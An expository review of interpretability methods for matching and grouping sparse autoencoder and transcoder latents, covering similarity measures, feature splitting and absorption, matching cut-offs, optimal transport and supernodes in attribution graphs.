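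Such a score depends on how accurate the descriptions are. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. They confidently described one coordinate in three incompatible ways when the sentences came from three different collections of text. Two latents' descriptions can therefore match because of the text people looked at.

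### How far the measures can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can give opposite results, even when the SAE rebuilds every activation exactly. Suppose a model represents only the strength of praise, as a number $z$ along one direction. One latent rebuilds the activation when $z$ is at most 2, and another when $z$ is above 2. Their decoder cosine is 1 because they have the same direction, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together.

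Conversely, suppose the model always represents two properties together and with equal strength, along perpendicular directions. An SAE may have one latent for each direction. These latents always activate together, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0 because the directions are perpendicular.

These are constructed examples, and the measures agree better in practice. Leask and colleagues compared two of their GPT-2 small dictionaries, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variation in the other. But the larger dictionary was only twice as large, so few latents can have split into many parts. The agreement could be weaker between dictionaries that differ more in size.

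Neither measure guarantees a similar effect on the output. If the later layers act approximately like a fixed matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$\text{causal}(j,k)=\rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

Two latents can have similar decoder directions but opposite effects on later layers. Suppose their directions are proportional to $u+0.2v$ and $u-0.2v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors at right angles. Their decoder cosine is 0.92. But if $u$ has no effect on the later layers, only the $v$ parts matter, and these point in opposite directions, so removing one latent has the opposite effect to removing the other. Latents whose directions are at right angles can also have identical effects.

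*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that researchers who match latents between SAEs report both how many pairs have a high decoder cosine similarity and how many of those also pass a test of their effect on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. This may be because fewer layers remain to magnify a small difference in direction.

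Comparing latents by their effects can make similar latents look different. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models and compared latents by their logit weights, which measure how much a latent's direction raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. One pair had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both latents were active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next. Their effects differed on the rest of the vocabulary, but those effects were small and probably irrelevant because those tokens were already very unlikely after "pone".

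The researchers then multiplied each latent's activity by its logit weight for the token that came next. This score, which excludes tokens that did not occur, agreed closely with activation similarity. They concluded that activation correlation was a good stand-in for both kinds of similarity in their single-layer models, where each latent acted almost directly on the output. In deeper models, many layers can lie between a latent and the output.

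### A latent split into equal parts

Suppose that latent P in the smaller dictionary is active at strength 1 on 300 favourable remarks. In the larger dictionary, three latents replace it, for enjoyment, admiration and gratitude. Each is active at strength 1 on 100 of these remarks. The activation similarity between P and the enjoyment latent is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{300\times 100}}\approx 0.58$$

Suvorikova and colleagues give the similarity between P and fragment $i$ as $\sqrt{m_i/m}$, where $m$ is the sum of P's squared activity and $m_i$ is the part of that sum that falls on fragment $i$. For a split into $k$ equal parts, this equals $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. A cut-off of 0.7 finds the two-way split but misses the three-way split, although the fragments together reproduce P exactly in both cases.

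Uneven splits cause a similar problem. A fragment needs at least 49% of P's squared activity to reach a similarity of 0.7. If P splits into parts with 90% and 10% of that activity, their similarities to P are 0.95 and 0.32, so a 0.7 cut-off excludes the smaller part. A cut-off of 0.4 would include all the parts of an equal split only if there were six or fewer.

Masked cosine and decoder cosine are both 1 for every fragment of P, however many there are, but they differ in other cases. The table below applies the formulas to the idealised examples from earlier sections. It assumes that the three colours and the three shapes are equally common, that "delicious" accounts for 10% of P's squared activity, and that the later layers act linearly and preserve angles.

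| Pair of latents | Decoder | Activation | Masked | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and one of its three fragments | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Two of the fragments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P before and after it loses "delicious" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| P and the latent that absorbs "delicious" | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Blue and blue square | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.41 |

Only decoder cosine can detect similarity between two fragments directly. The other three measures give 0 because the fragments are never active on the same input. Causal similarity is 0 even if both fragments make exactly the same words more likely. A researcher looking for fragments within a single dictionary, with no broader latent to compare them with, therefore cannot rely on any measure that requires the latents to be active together.

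Masked cosine mostly measures whether the inputs that activate one latent also activate the other. It is 1 for a real fragment, but also for the blue square and for the latent that absorbs "delicious". A latent active at the same strength on every token would score highly with almost any other latent. For example, its masked cosine would be 0.87 with a latent whose activation strengths were spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

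A high score can also hide absorption. After P stops responding to "delicious", it still has an activation similarity of 0.95 with its earlier version, so researchers using any of the current cut-offs would treat the two as the same feature.

### Cut-offs in use

Bricken and colleagues connected two latents in their graph when the masked cosine exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the richness of the splitting. They did not intend it to establish which latents are the same feature.

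Leask and colleagues used a cut-off for a different purpose, to find which latents in a larger SAE carried information that a smaller one lacked. They compared each latent in the larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in the smaller one by decoder cosine similarity. The cut-off was 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

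Both values came from exploratory analysis. The researchers added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. In GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those above it tended to increase it, presumably because the smaller SAE already supplied the same information. In Gemma Scope, the cut-off was about 0.4. The researchers also plotted how well every possible cut-off predicted a latent's effect, and found that the cosine helped predict whether a latent would reduce or increase the error.

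This cut-off is the best supported of the group, because the researchers checked it against reconstruction error as well as similarity. But reconstruction error doesn't directly measure whether two latents are the same feature, and the check gave different cut-offs for the two models. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 counts as a match in Gemma Scope but not in GPT-2 small. The similarities also had no natural gap at 0.7. Leask and colleagues found a cluster of latents with close matches and a long tail of others, and Shi and colleagues point out that the cut-off divides a continuous range.

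Two latents can have a cosine similarity far above chance and still concern different things, so beating chance is not enough to show that they are the same feature. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The "make sure" latent has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary, yet latents there that concern different things have a cosine of about 0.3 with it.

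Later papers have also used 0.7 to test whether SAEs trained from different random starting points (seeds) learn the same latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts the value as a convention from Gerasimov and colleagues. It calls a latent stable if every other SAE contains a match of at least 0.7 and unstable if none does, and it leaves out the latents in between.

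*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, but it ignores the sign, so two latents that point in nearly opposite directions count as a match. It adds a stricter test that requires both the encoder rows and the decoder directions to match.

The same paper excludes latents that failed during training by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 between each latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. The values form two well-separated groups, so any cut-off in the gap between them gives nearly the same result.

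Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of the matching cut-off in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Raising the cut-off lowered the share of stable latents for every type of SAE they had trained on GPT-2 small, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. The standard design was the most stable, and two designs that limit the number of active latents were the least stable. A change of cut-off may therefore affect whether a claim such as "most latents are stable" holds, even when it doesn't change how designs compare.

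Changing the similarity measure doesn't always change how methods rank. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several methods of building dictionaries for an image model, matching entries once by decoder cosine and once by their activity on 50,000 images. The methods ranked the same both times.

A cut-off can also exaggerate small differences. Shi and colleagues describe two tests on artificial data in which the true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it, and in one setting only 3 of 3,200 directions passed. Chanin averaged the cosines of matched pairs and reported averages from 0.56 to 0.79. The two tests used different data, so their results are not directly comparable. But an SAE in which every latent had a cosine of 0.79 with its true direction would match Chanin's highest average, yet recover no directions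 under the 0.8 cut-off.

### From pairs to groups

After measuring how similar latents are, researchers still have to decide which ones may match. Leask and colleagues compared each latent with its nearest neighbour, and several latents could share a neighbour. The usual alternative is the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one to maximise total similarity.

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters most when latents split. If three fragments have the same direction as latent P, the nearest-neighbour rule matches all three to P. One-to-one matching can match only one of them to P, so the other two are matched to less similar latents or left unmatched, even though their cosine similarity with P is 1.

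In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared the two rules on SAEs trained from different seeds. The average similarity was only slightly higher under the nearest-neighbour rule. The latents that scored better under that rule were those whose nearest neighbour was already paired with another latent. Both averages followed very similar trends, falling when the researchers added latents to the dictionary or allowed more latents to be active, and rising with longer training. The same cut-off is therefore harder to reach in a larger dictionary.

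To find sets of latents that could replace one another, Leask and colleagues linked a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the cut-off. Latents linked directly or through other latents formed a group. A group can therefore include latents that aren't similar to each other.

Suppose latents A, B and C have directions in one plane, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. A and B have a cosine of 0.77, as do B and C. With a cut-off of 0.7, A joins B and B joins C, so all three are in one group, although A and C have a cosine of only 0.17. With a cut-off of 0.4, two latents that both join a third can have a cosine as low as −0.68, which means they point in largely opposite directions.

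The colours and shapes are a more realistic example. The latent for blue squares has a cosine of 0.71 with both the latent for blue and the latent for square, just above the cut-off, so all three go in the same group. The latent for red squares adds red to that group, and so on, until the group contains all six latents of the small dictionary and all nine of the large one. With a cut-off of 0.72, no two of the 15 latents are grouped together.

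One remedy is to require every pair in a group to pass the cut-off. B then has to go with either A or C, and the choice is arbitrary because B is equally close to both. Another remedy is to let groups overlap. This suits combinations such as blue squares, but it no longer divides the dictionary into separate features. Researchers who group the latents in an attribution graph face the same decision.

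Chaining is sometimes correct. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, the latents for Monday and Thursday can have very different directions and still be parts of one feature. A chain through the days between them would correctly put them in one group. But seven latents spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of only 0.62. A cut-off of 0.7 would leave all seven separate, although it would group 16 latents spaced evenly around the same circle.

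### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues looked for the latents a classifier needs to detect a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They did this without comparing the latents with one another. They studied Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

The researchers gave the model prompts containing a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations) on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing. The probes provided a reference for what the activations contain, independent of any SAE.

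The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of detected words that really start with the letter) and recall $R$ (the share of words with the letter that the classifier detects):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For each letter, the researchers first took the single latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. These latents performed worse than the probes in every SAE. For example, the latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81.

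To find out whether several latents shared a letter, the researchers used k-sparse probing. They trained a classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights. Then they trained an ordinary classifier on only those $k$ latents, for every $k$ from 1 to 15. If adding another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split.

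For L, which has separate uppercase and lowercase latents, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later latent added less than 0.01. For N, F1 barely changed after the first latent.

The cut-off of 0.03 effectively sets a minimum size for fragments. If the latents make no false detections ($P=1$), the last fragment must cover at least about 6% of the words with that letter to raise F1 from 0.97 to 1. A latent for a single word such as "short" covers far less, so it could not count as part of a split in this way. Chanin and colleagues handled such latents with a separate test for absorption.

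This test starts from words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents is active. For each word, the researchers estimated how much every active latent contributed to the model's preference for the correct letter, measured as the score of that letter minus the average score of the others. They recorded an absorption if the latent with the largest contribution had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and led the next latent by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

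$$\frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If a letter had more than 200 missed words, they estimated the number of absorptions from a random 200.

The absorption rate rose with SAE width and sparsity, reaching a mean of about 0.35 according to Shi and colleagues. At that rate, a more specific latent represented the letter in place of the general one in roughly a third of the words the probe classified correctly. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in SAEs they had trained on two other small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

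Chanin and colleagues set all three cut-offs by inspecting examples, and gave the ranges that they expected to work about equally well:

| Condition | Cut-off | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 that counts as a split | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine between the absorbing latent and the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead over the next-largest contribution | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

The clearest cases support the last range. For the word "short", the absorbing latent had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was below 0.5. The range for F1 is less reassuring. Under the same assumptions as before, a cut-off of 0.01 accepts fragments that cover 2% of the words, while a cut-off of 0.05 requires fragments to cover nearly 10%. In the cases the researchers looked at, the rises in F1 were clearly above or below the whole range, but other ideas may split into pieces of intermediate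 size.

The researchers checked one choice by recalculating the rates with the correct letter compared to the strongest other letter instead of the average, and the curves had almost the same shape. But Shi and colleagues note that the study does not estimate how often the test reports absorption where there is none.

Chanin and colleagues expected the measured absorption rate to be too low, if anything, because the test misses cases where several latents absorb a letter together and cases where the main latent stays weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has moved the letter's information from the word's position to the position where it will write its answer, so removing a latent at the word no longer changes the answer.

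They suggested a variant without this limit, which measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction $p$ comes from latent $l$:

$$\frac{f_l(x)\,d_l\cdot p}{x\cdot p}$$

This method works in every layer and is faster, but it does not show that the model uses the latent. It also needs a new cut-off, and counting several absorbing latents requires a limit on how many to include, which the researchers considered hard to set in a principled way.

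Even with these weaknesses, the study finds fragments that a similarity cut-off would miss. The main S latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the S probe, and the latent for "short" had 0.12. If the probe direction is all the two latents share, their cosine similarity with each other is only about 0.07, which is too low for any cut-off in use to group them.

The method requires a correct label for every word. For positive sentiment, a researcher would need texts that people have labelled as positive or negative. Whether they label "not bad at all" as positive would then affect which latents belong to the feature.

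### Optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a graded one. Their method, optimal transport, treats each latent as a quantity of material and looks for the cheapest way to turn one dictionary into another. A latent's quantity, or mass, is its average squared activity as a share of the total for its dictionary. Write $a_j$ for the masses in one dictionary and $b_k$ for those in the other. Moving material from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

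$$c_{jk}=2\big(1-\rho(j,k)\big)$$

per unit, so it is free if the two are always active in proportion. A transport plan is a table $P_{jk}$ of the amounts moved. Each latent must send out exactly its own mass and receive exactly its own mass:

$$\sum_k P_{jk}=a_j,\qquad \sum_j P_{jk}=b_k$$

Among all such plans, the method chooses the one that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b)$$

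The KL term measures how far the plan is from one that divides each latent's mass among all the latents in the other dictionary in proportion to their masses. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore gives a more spread-out plan.

If the plan involves only P and its three equal fragments, a third of P's mass goes to each fragment. The three shares add up to 100%, so the method treats the group as a full replacement even though each fragment has a similarity of only 0.58 with P. In the other direction, all of each fragment's mass goes to P. Together, the two directions show which latent is part of which, unlike a single similarity score. In an idealised case of absorption, the share of P's mass that goes to the absorbing latent approaches the share that latent has taken over as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

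Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories, using 64-latent SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Two of these SAEs each had a latent with "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top tokens. On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's mass. The second latent therefore had about 1.8 times as much mass as the first, and the rest of it came from other latents in the first SAE. The plan suggests that the first latent corresponds to roughly half of the second, whereas a cut-off would have recorded only a match or no match.

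Researchers still have to choose which similarity measure determines the costs. The formula above uses activation similarity, but decoder cosine or causal similarity would also work, and would give different plans. With decoder cosine, the cost of moving mass from P to its fragments would be zero.

Researchers must also choose the text on which to compare latents. Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about families with stories about animals, using the same SAEs. They tested whether the shares sent between selected latents were the same for both topics, and rejected that hypothesis in 91 of 120 tests. Two latents can therefore correspond more closely on one topic than on another.

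Measuring mass by squared activity gives most weight to latents that are often or strongly active. When all latents had equal mass, the overall difference between the two topics was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. Any positive value moves at least a little mass from every latent to every other, so even comparing an SAE with itself gives a cost above zero. Correcting for this reduced the measured difference between the topics by about 75% at $\varepsilon=0.6$, but had little effect at values up to 0.3. If $\varepsilon$ is very small, though, slight errors in the costs can change the plan considerably.

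Because all of a latent's mass must go somewhere, a latent with no counterpart still appears to have partners. The "make sure" latent's mass would go to latents for other things at a high transport cost, so a researcher has to check the costs as well as the shares. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), Cao, Do and Thai instead calculate a separate transport distance for each pair of latents, based on the activations on which each latent is active, and match a latent to the nearest one on a shortlist of candidates. The length of the shortlist is another setting chosen by hand, and the result is again a single match.

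Researchers again need a cut-off if they want to use a transport plan to measure how much of a latent has a true counterpart. Suvorikova and colleagues define this amount as the share of the latent's mass that goes to partners at a transport cost below a chosen limit. Moving mass from P to each of its three equal fragments has a transport cost of about 0.85 per unit, so all of P has a counterpart if the limit is 0.9, and none of it does if the limit is 0.8.

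## How are fragments merged by hand, and can the merging be automated?

To explain how a model answered one prompt, researchers usually group latents by hand instead of using the similarity scores in the previous section, which compare latents over many kinds of text. They start with an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced other latents or the output as the model processed the prompt. They then inspect each latent and decide which ones did the same job on that prompt. A group they treat as a single node is called a supernode.

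The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

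### Building and pruning the graph

The latents in this graph belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE rebuilds the activation it reads, a transcoder predicts the output of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and adds directions to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.

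Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to calculate the links. If latent $s$ has activity $a_s$ on the prompt, its effect on a later latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the change in the input to $t$ for each unit of activity in $s$. The calculation holds the model's attention fixed, so the graph cannot explain why the model drew on some earlier tokens and not others. Besides latents, the graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, for possible next tokens, and for errors, which are the parts of the computation that the transcoder fails to predict.

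Around a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers therefore remove the nodes that matter least to the output. They ignore the sign of each link and rescale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of rescaled links and $I$ the identity matrix, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

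$$M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" latent and 40% from a Texas latent, and the "say Austin" latent gets half of its own input from the Texas latent. The Texas latent's influence on the output is then $0.4+0.6\times 0.5=0.7$, so it ranks above the "say Austin" latent, at 0.6, even though its direct link to the output is weaker.

The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, and then the links responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, to preserve the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call them arbitrary. Pruning typically keeps about one in ten nodes and one in 500 links, which often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Because pruning comes before grouping, it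 can remove a fragment with little influence of its own before anyone can add it to a group.

### From latents to supernodes

To label a latent, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and its links in the graph. Latents in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to particular words. Many in late layers are also easy because they promote particular words, and they get labels such as "say Austin". Latents in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

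Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, list some of the latents that are active in Gemma 2 2B on almost the same prompt:

| Label | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Texas and its cities and counties | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
| Dallas | Dallas and local institutions | no clear pattern given |
| say capital city | words such as "in" and "from" before a place name | "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra" |
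| say "governor" | names of states and state officials | "governor" |
| city list | names of large cities, often in lists | "Seattle", "Chicago", "London" |
| capital (economics) | "capital" in texts about finance | no clear pattern given |

The Texas latent clearly belongs with any others about the state. The economics latent is harder to place because it responds to the word "capital" in the prompt, but in the wrong sense. A researcher who groups latents by the words they detect would put it with the other "capital" latents, while one who groups them by meaning would leave it out.

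Example texts can also mislead the reader. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could plot each latent's activity on every pair of two-digit numbers, which showed exactly what it responded to. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, one latent responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had labelled it as representing sums ending in 5 because a 5 came next in the examples.

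For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped latents into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The model seemed to take the two steps, although the researchers saw signs of a shortcut alongside them.

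The diagram depends on how the researchers group the latents into supernodes. The arrow from one supernode to another combines the links between their members, and links inside a supernode are hidden. If the researchers had put the latents for Dallas and Texas in one supernode, the diagram would not have shown the first step, from Dallas to Texas.

### Testing a supernode

The graph describes the transcoder, which might not work the way the model does. To check, Lindsey and colleagues finalized the groups and labels, then intervened on the model itself. They set all the latents in a group to a negative multiple of their original activity and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output. According to Ameisen and colleagues, setting latents to zero often isn't enough to change the output, probably because the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

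Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group reduced the activity of "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

They also tried to replace Texas with another state. They built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of latents for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

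The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about Texas, but weaker evidence about which latents belong to that step. If two of ten latents in the group had nothing to do with Texas, suppressing all ten could still remove "Austin". Some other results are also less informative than they seem, because the method guarantees certain direct effects between latents. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

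The size of a group also affects how much an intervention on it changes the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt in which the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Their supernode for saying "D" had six latents, while the one for saying "A" had one. Reversing the activity of the "A" supernode had little effect on the answer, partly because the supernode was so small, but the intervention did have an effect at five times that strength. A researcher who tried only the weaker intervention might have concluded that the group did not matter.

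### Why the groups depend on the prompt

In the acronym graph, three latents are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped all three. On a prompt about capitalisation, the three latents might need to stay separate.

The right group for Texas likewise depends on the prompt. Patel and colleagues suggest that, on the Dallas prompt, neighbouring Southern states could form one supernode while Texas keeps its own. Texas is a step towards the answer, while the neighbours are only related or competing ideas. If the prompt asked about Tulsa, Oklahoma would need its own supernode and Texas could join the neighbours.

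Some groups of latents make sense only for one prompt. To explain how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put latents for "Michael", Michael Jordan and other celebrities in one supernode. They also included a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan, because it was active on his name in this prompt.

A fixed similarity measure cannot adapt to the prompt in this way. The cosine similarity between the decoder directions for Texas and Oklahoma is the same whether the prompt is about Dallas or Tulsa. Cao, Do and Thai also use their transport distance between latents, described in the previous section, to compress circuits. This distance has the same limitation if it is computed from activations on a general collection of text. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents by decoder direction and by their links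 in the graph, but no automated method produced all the kinds of group they needed. They grouped latents by the texts that activate them, by their effects on the output or by their links, depending on which claim about the mechanism they wanted to illustrate.

Grouping latents that are often active together would solve only part of the problem. It would help with the three latents for "Digital", which are active on the same token. But the fragments in an ideal split are never active on the same input, and a graph for one prompt contains only the fragments active on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. A supernode for saying "during" can therefore contain different latents on different prompts, which makes it hard to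 tell whether the model uses the same mechanism each time.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping is "inherently somewhat subjective", labour-intensive and likely to lose information. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two hours. Even after such work, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

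### Giving the task to a language model

Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group the latents in the pruned graph. It wrote a short description of each latent based on five texts that strongly activate the latent and the tokens the latent most promotes and suppresses. It then grouped the descriptions in three phases. The input to each phase also included the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

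In the first phase, GPT-5 mini received the 50 most influential latents and proposed named groups, and could leave out any latent that seemed irrelevant. It then received the remaining latents in batches of 50 and assigned them to the existing groups, left them out or, in rare cases, started a new group. In the last phase, it reviewed the whole result, dropping irrelevant groups, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced latents.

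The procedure cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 latents, and about $0.60 for one with around 585. At the lower price, 1,000 graphs cost about $50, while annotating them by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. The researchers annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model choose ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained several groups about rivers, although the sentence did not mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

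The main test used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable latent but the pipeline had not grouped it. In the third, no such latent had survived pruning. Suppressing the groups generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

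Automation removes the labour, but researchers still supply much of the judgement through their instructions. They instruct GPT-5 mini to separate latents that promote a word from latents that represent it, to ignore most grammar, and to put latents for the wrong sense of a word, such as the "capital" latent from finance, into a general group. Some of the advice is closely fitted to the test. For the last phase, they recommend keeping groups for neighbouring states and nearby countries, since these may be competing answers. The result of 97 out of 100 comes from a task on which the researchers already knew what a good grouping would look like.

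The result also depends on whether the pipeline is grouping transcoder latents or the model's own neurons. When Patel and colleagues applied it to the neurons on the same 100 prompts, it placed only 21.6% of them in groups, compared with 60.2% of the latents. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the latents but not among the neurons.

### Grouping by inputs and effects

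Another approach groups units by what they do in the graph, and uses a language model only to describe the groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though it would also work on latents. For each neuron on each prompt, the method calculates an input profile, which lists how much of the neuron's activity comes from each token of the prompt, and an output profile, which lists how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token.

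Let $p$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles on one prompt, and $q$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the neurons on that prompt is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

which is high only if both values are high. If $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, for example, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of zero.

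The method then averages the similarity over all prompts on which both neurons survived pruning. If there are none, the similarity is zero, so two fragments that are never active on the same prompt cannot match directly, though they can still end up in the same group through neurons that resemble both. Spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into groups, then produces the supernodes. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

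Arora and colleagues compared the method with standard clustering algorithms that use both profiles as one long list. With 64 groups, the results were:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| K-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined list | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

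The silhouette score is close to 1 if neurons are much more similar to their own group than to any other, and close to 0 if the groups overlap. ADAG does better than the standard algorithms on all three measures. But the measures reflect the researchers' own definition of a good supernode, and so does the algorithm's design. A silhouette score of 0.19 is also low, which suggests that the neurons do not naturally form 64 separate groups.

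On the Dallas prompt, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Going by its label, this group combines the two steps that Lindsey and colleagues kept separate. The intervention shows that the group affects the answer, but it cannot show that the model goes from Dallas to Texas.

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a prompt that sometimes made Llama give harmful medical advice. ADAG divided the neurons into 20 groups. Without any intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful. The rate rose to 88% when the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", and to 90% when they doubled the activity of another group, which responded to the word "ridiculous". ADAG can therefore find groups with large effects without a person sorting the neurons, but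 its labels are less dependable. For example, switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the harmful responses, but the researchers think this group is involved in following instructions in general.

### Grouping by responses to related prompts

A latent's role can be hard to identify from a single prompt. In a graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, one latent is most active on the word "is". It could detect that word or promote whatever comes next. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, resolve such cases by running the model on a few related prompts. The latent was active on "is", "as" and "the" in these prompts, and its strongest response by far was to a "the" just before "capital city". The researchers concluded that it promotes "capital". However, it was also active on "is" in "The capital city of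 Texas is Austin", where the next word is "Austin", so the evidence is not entirely clean.

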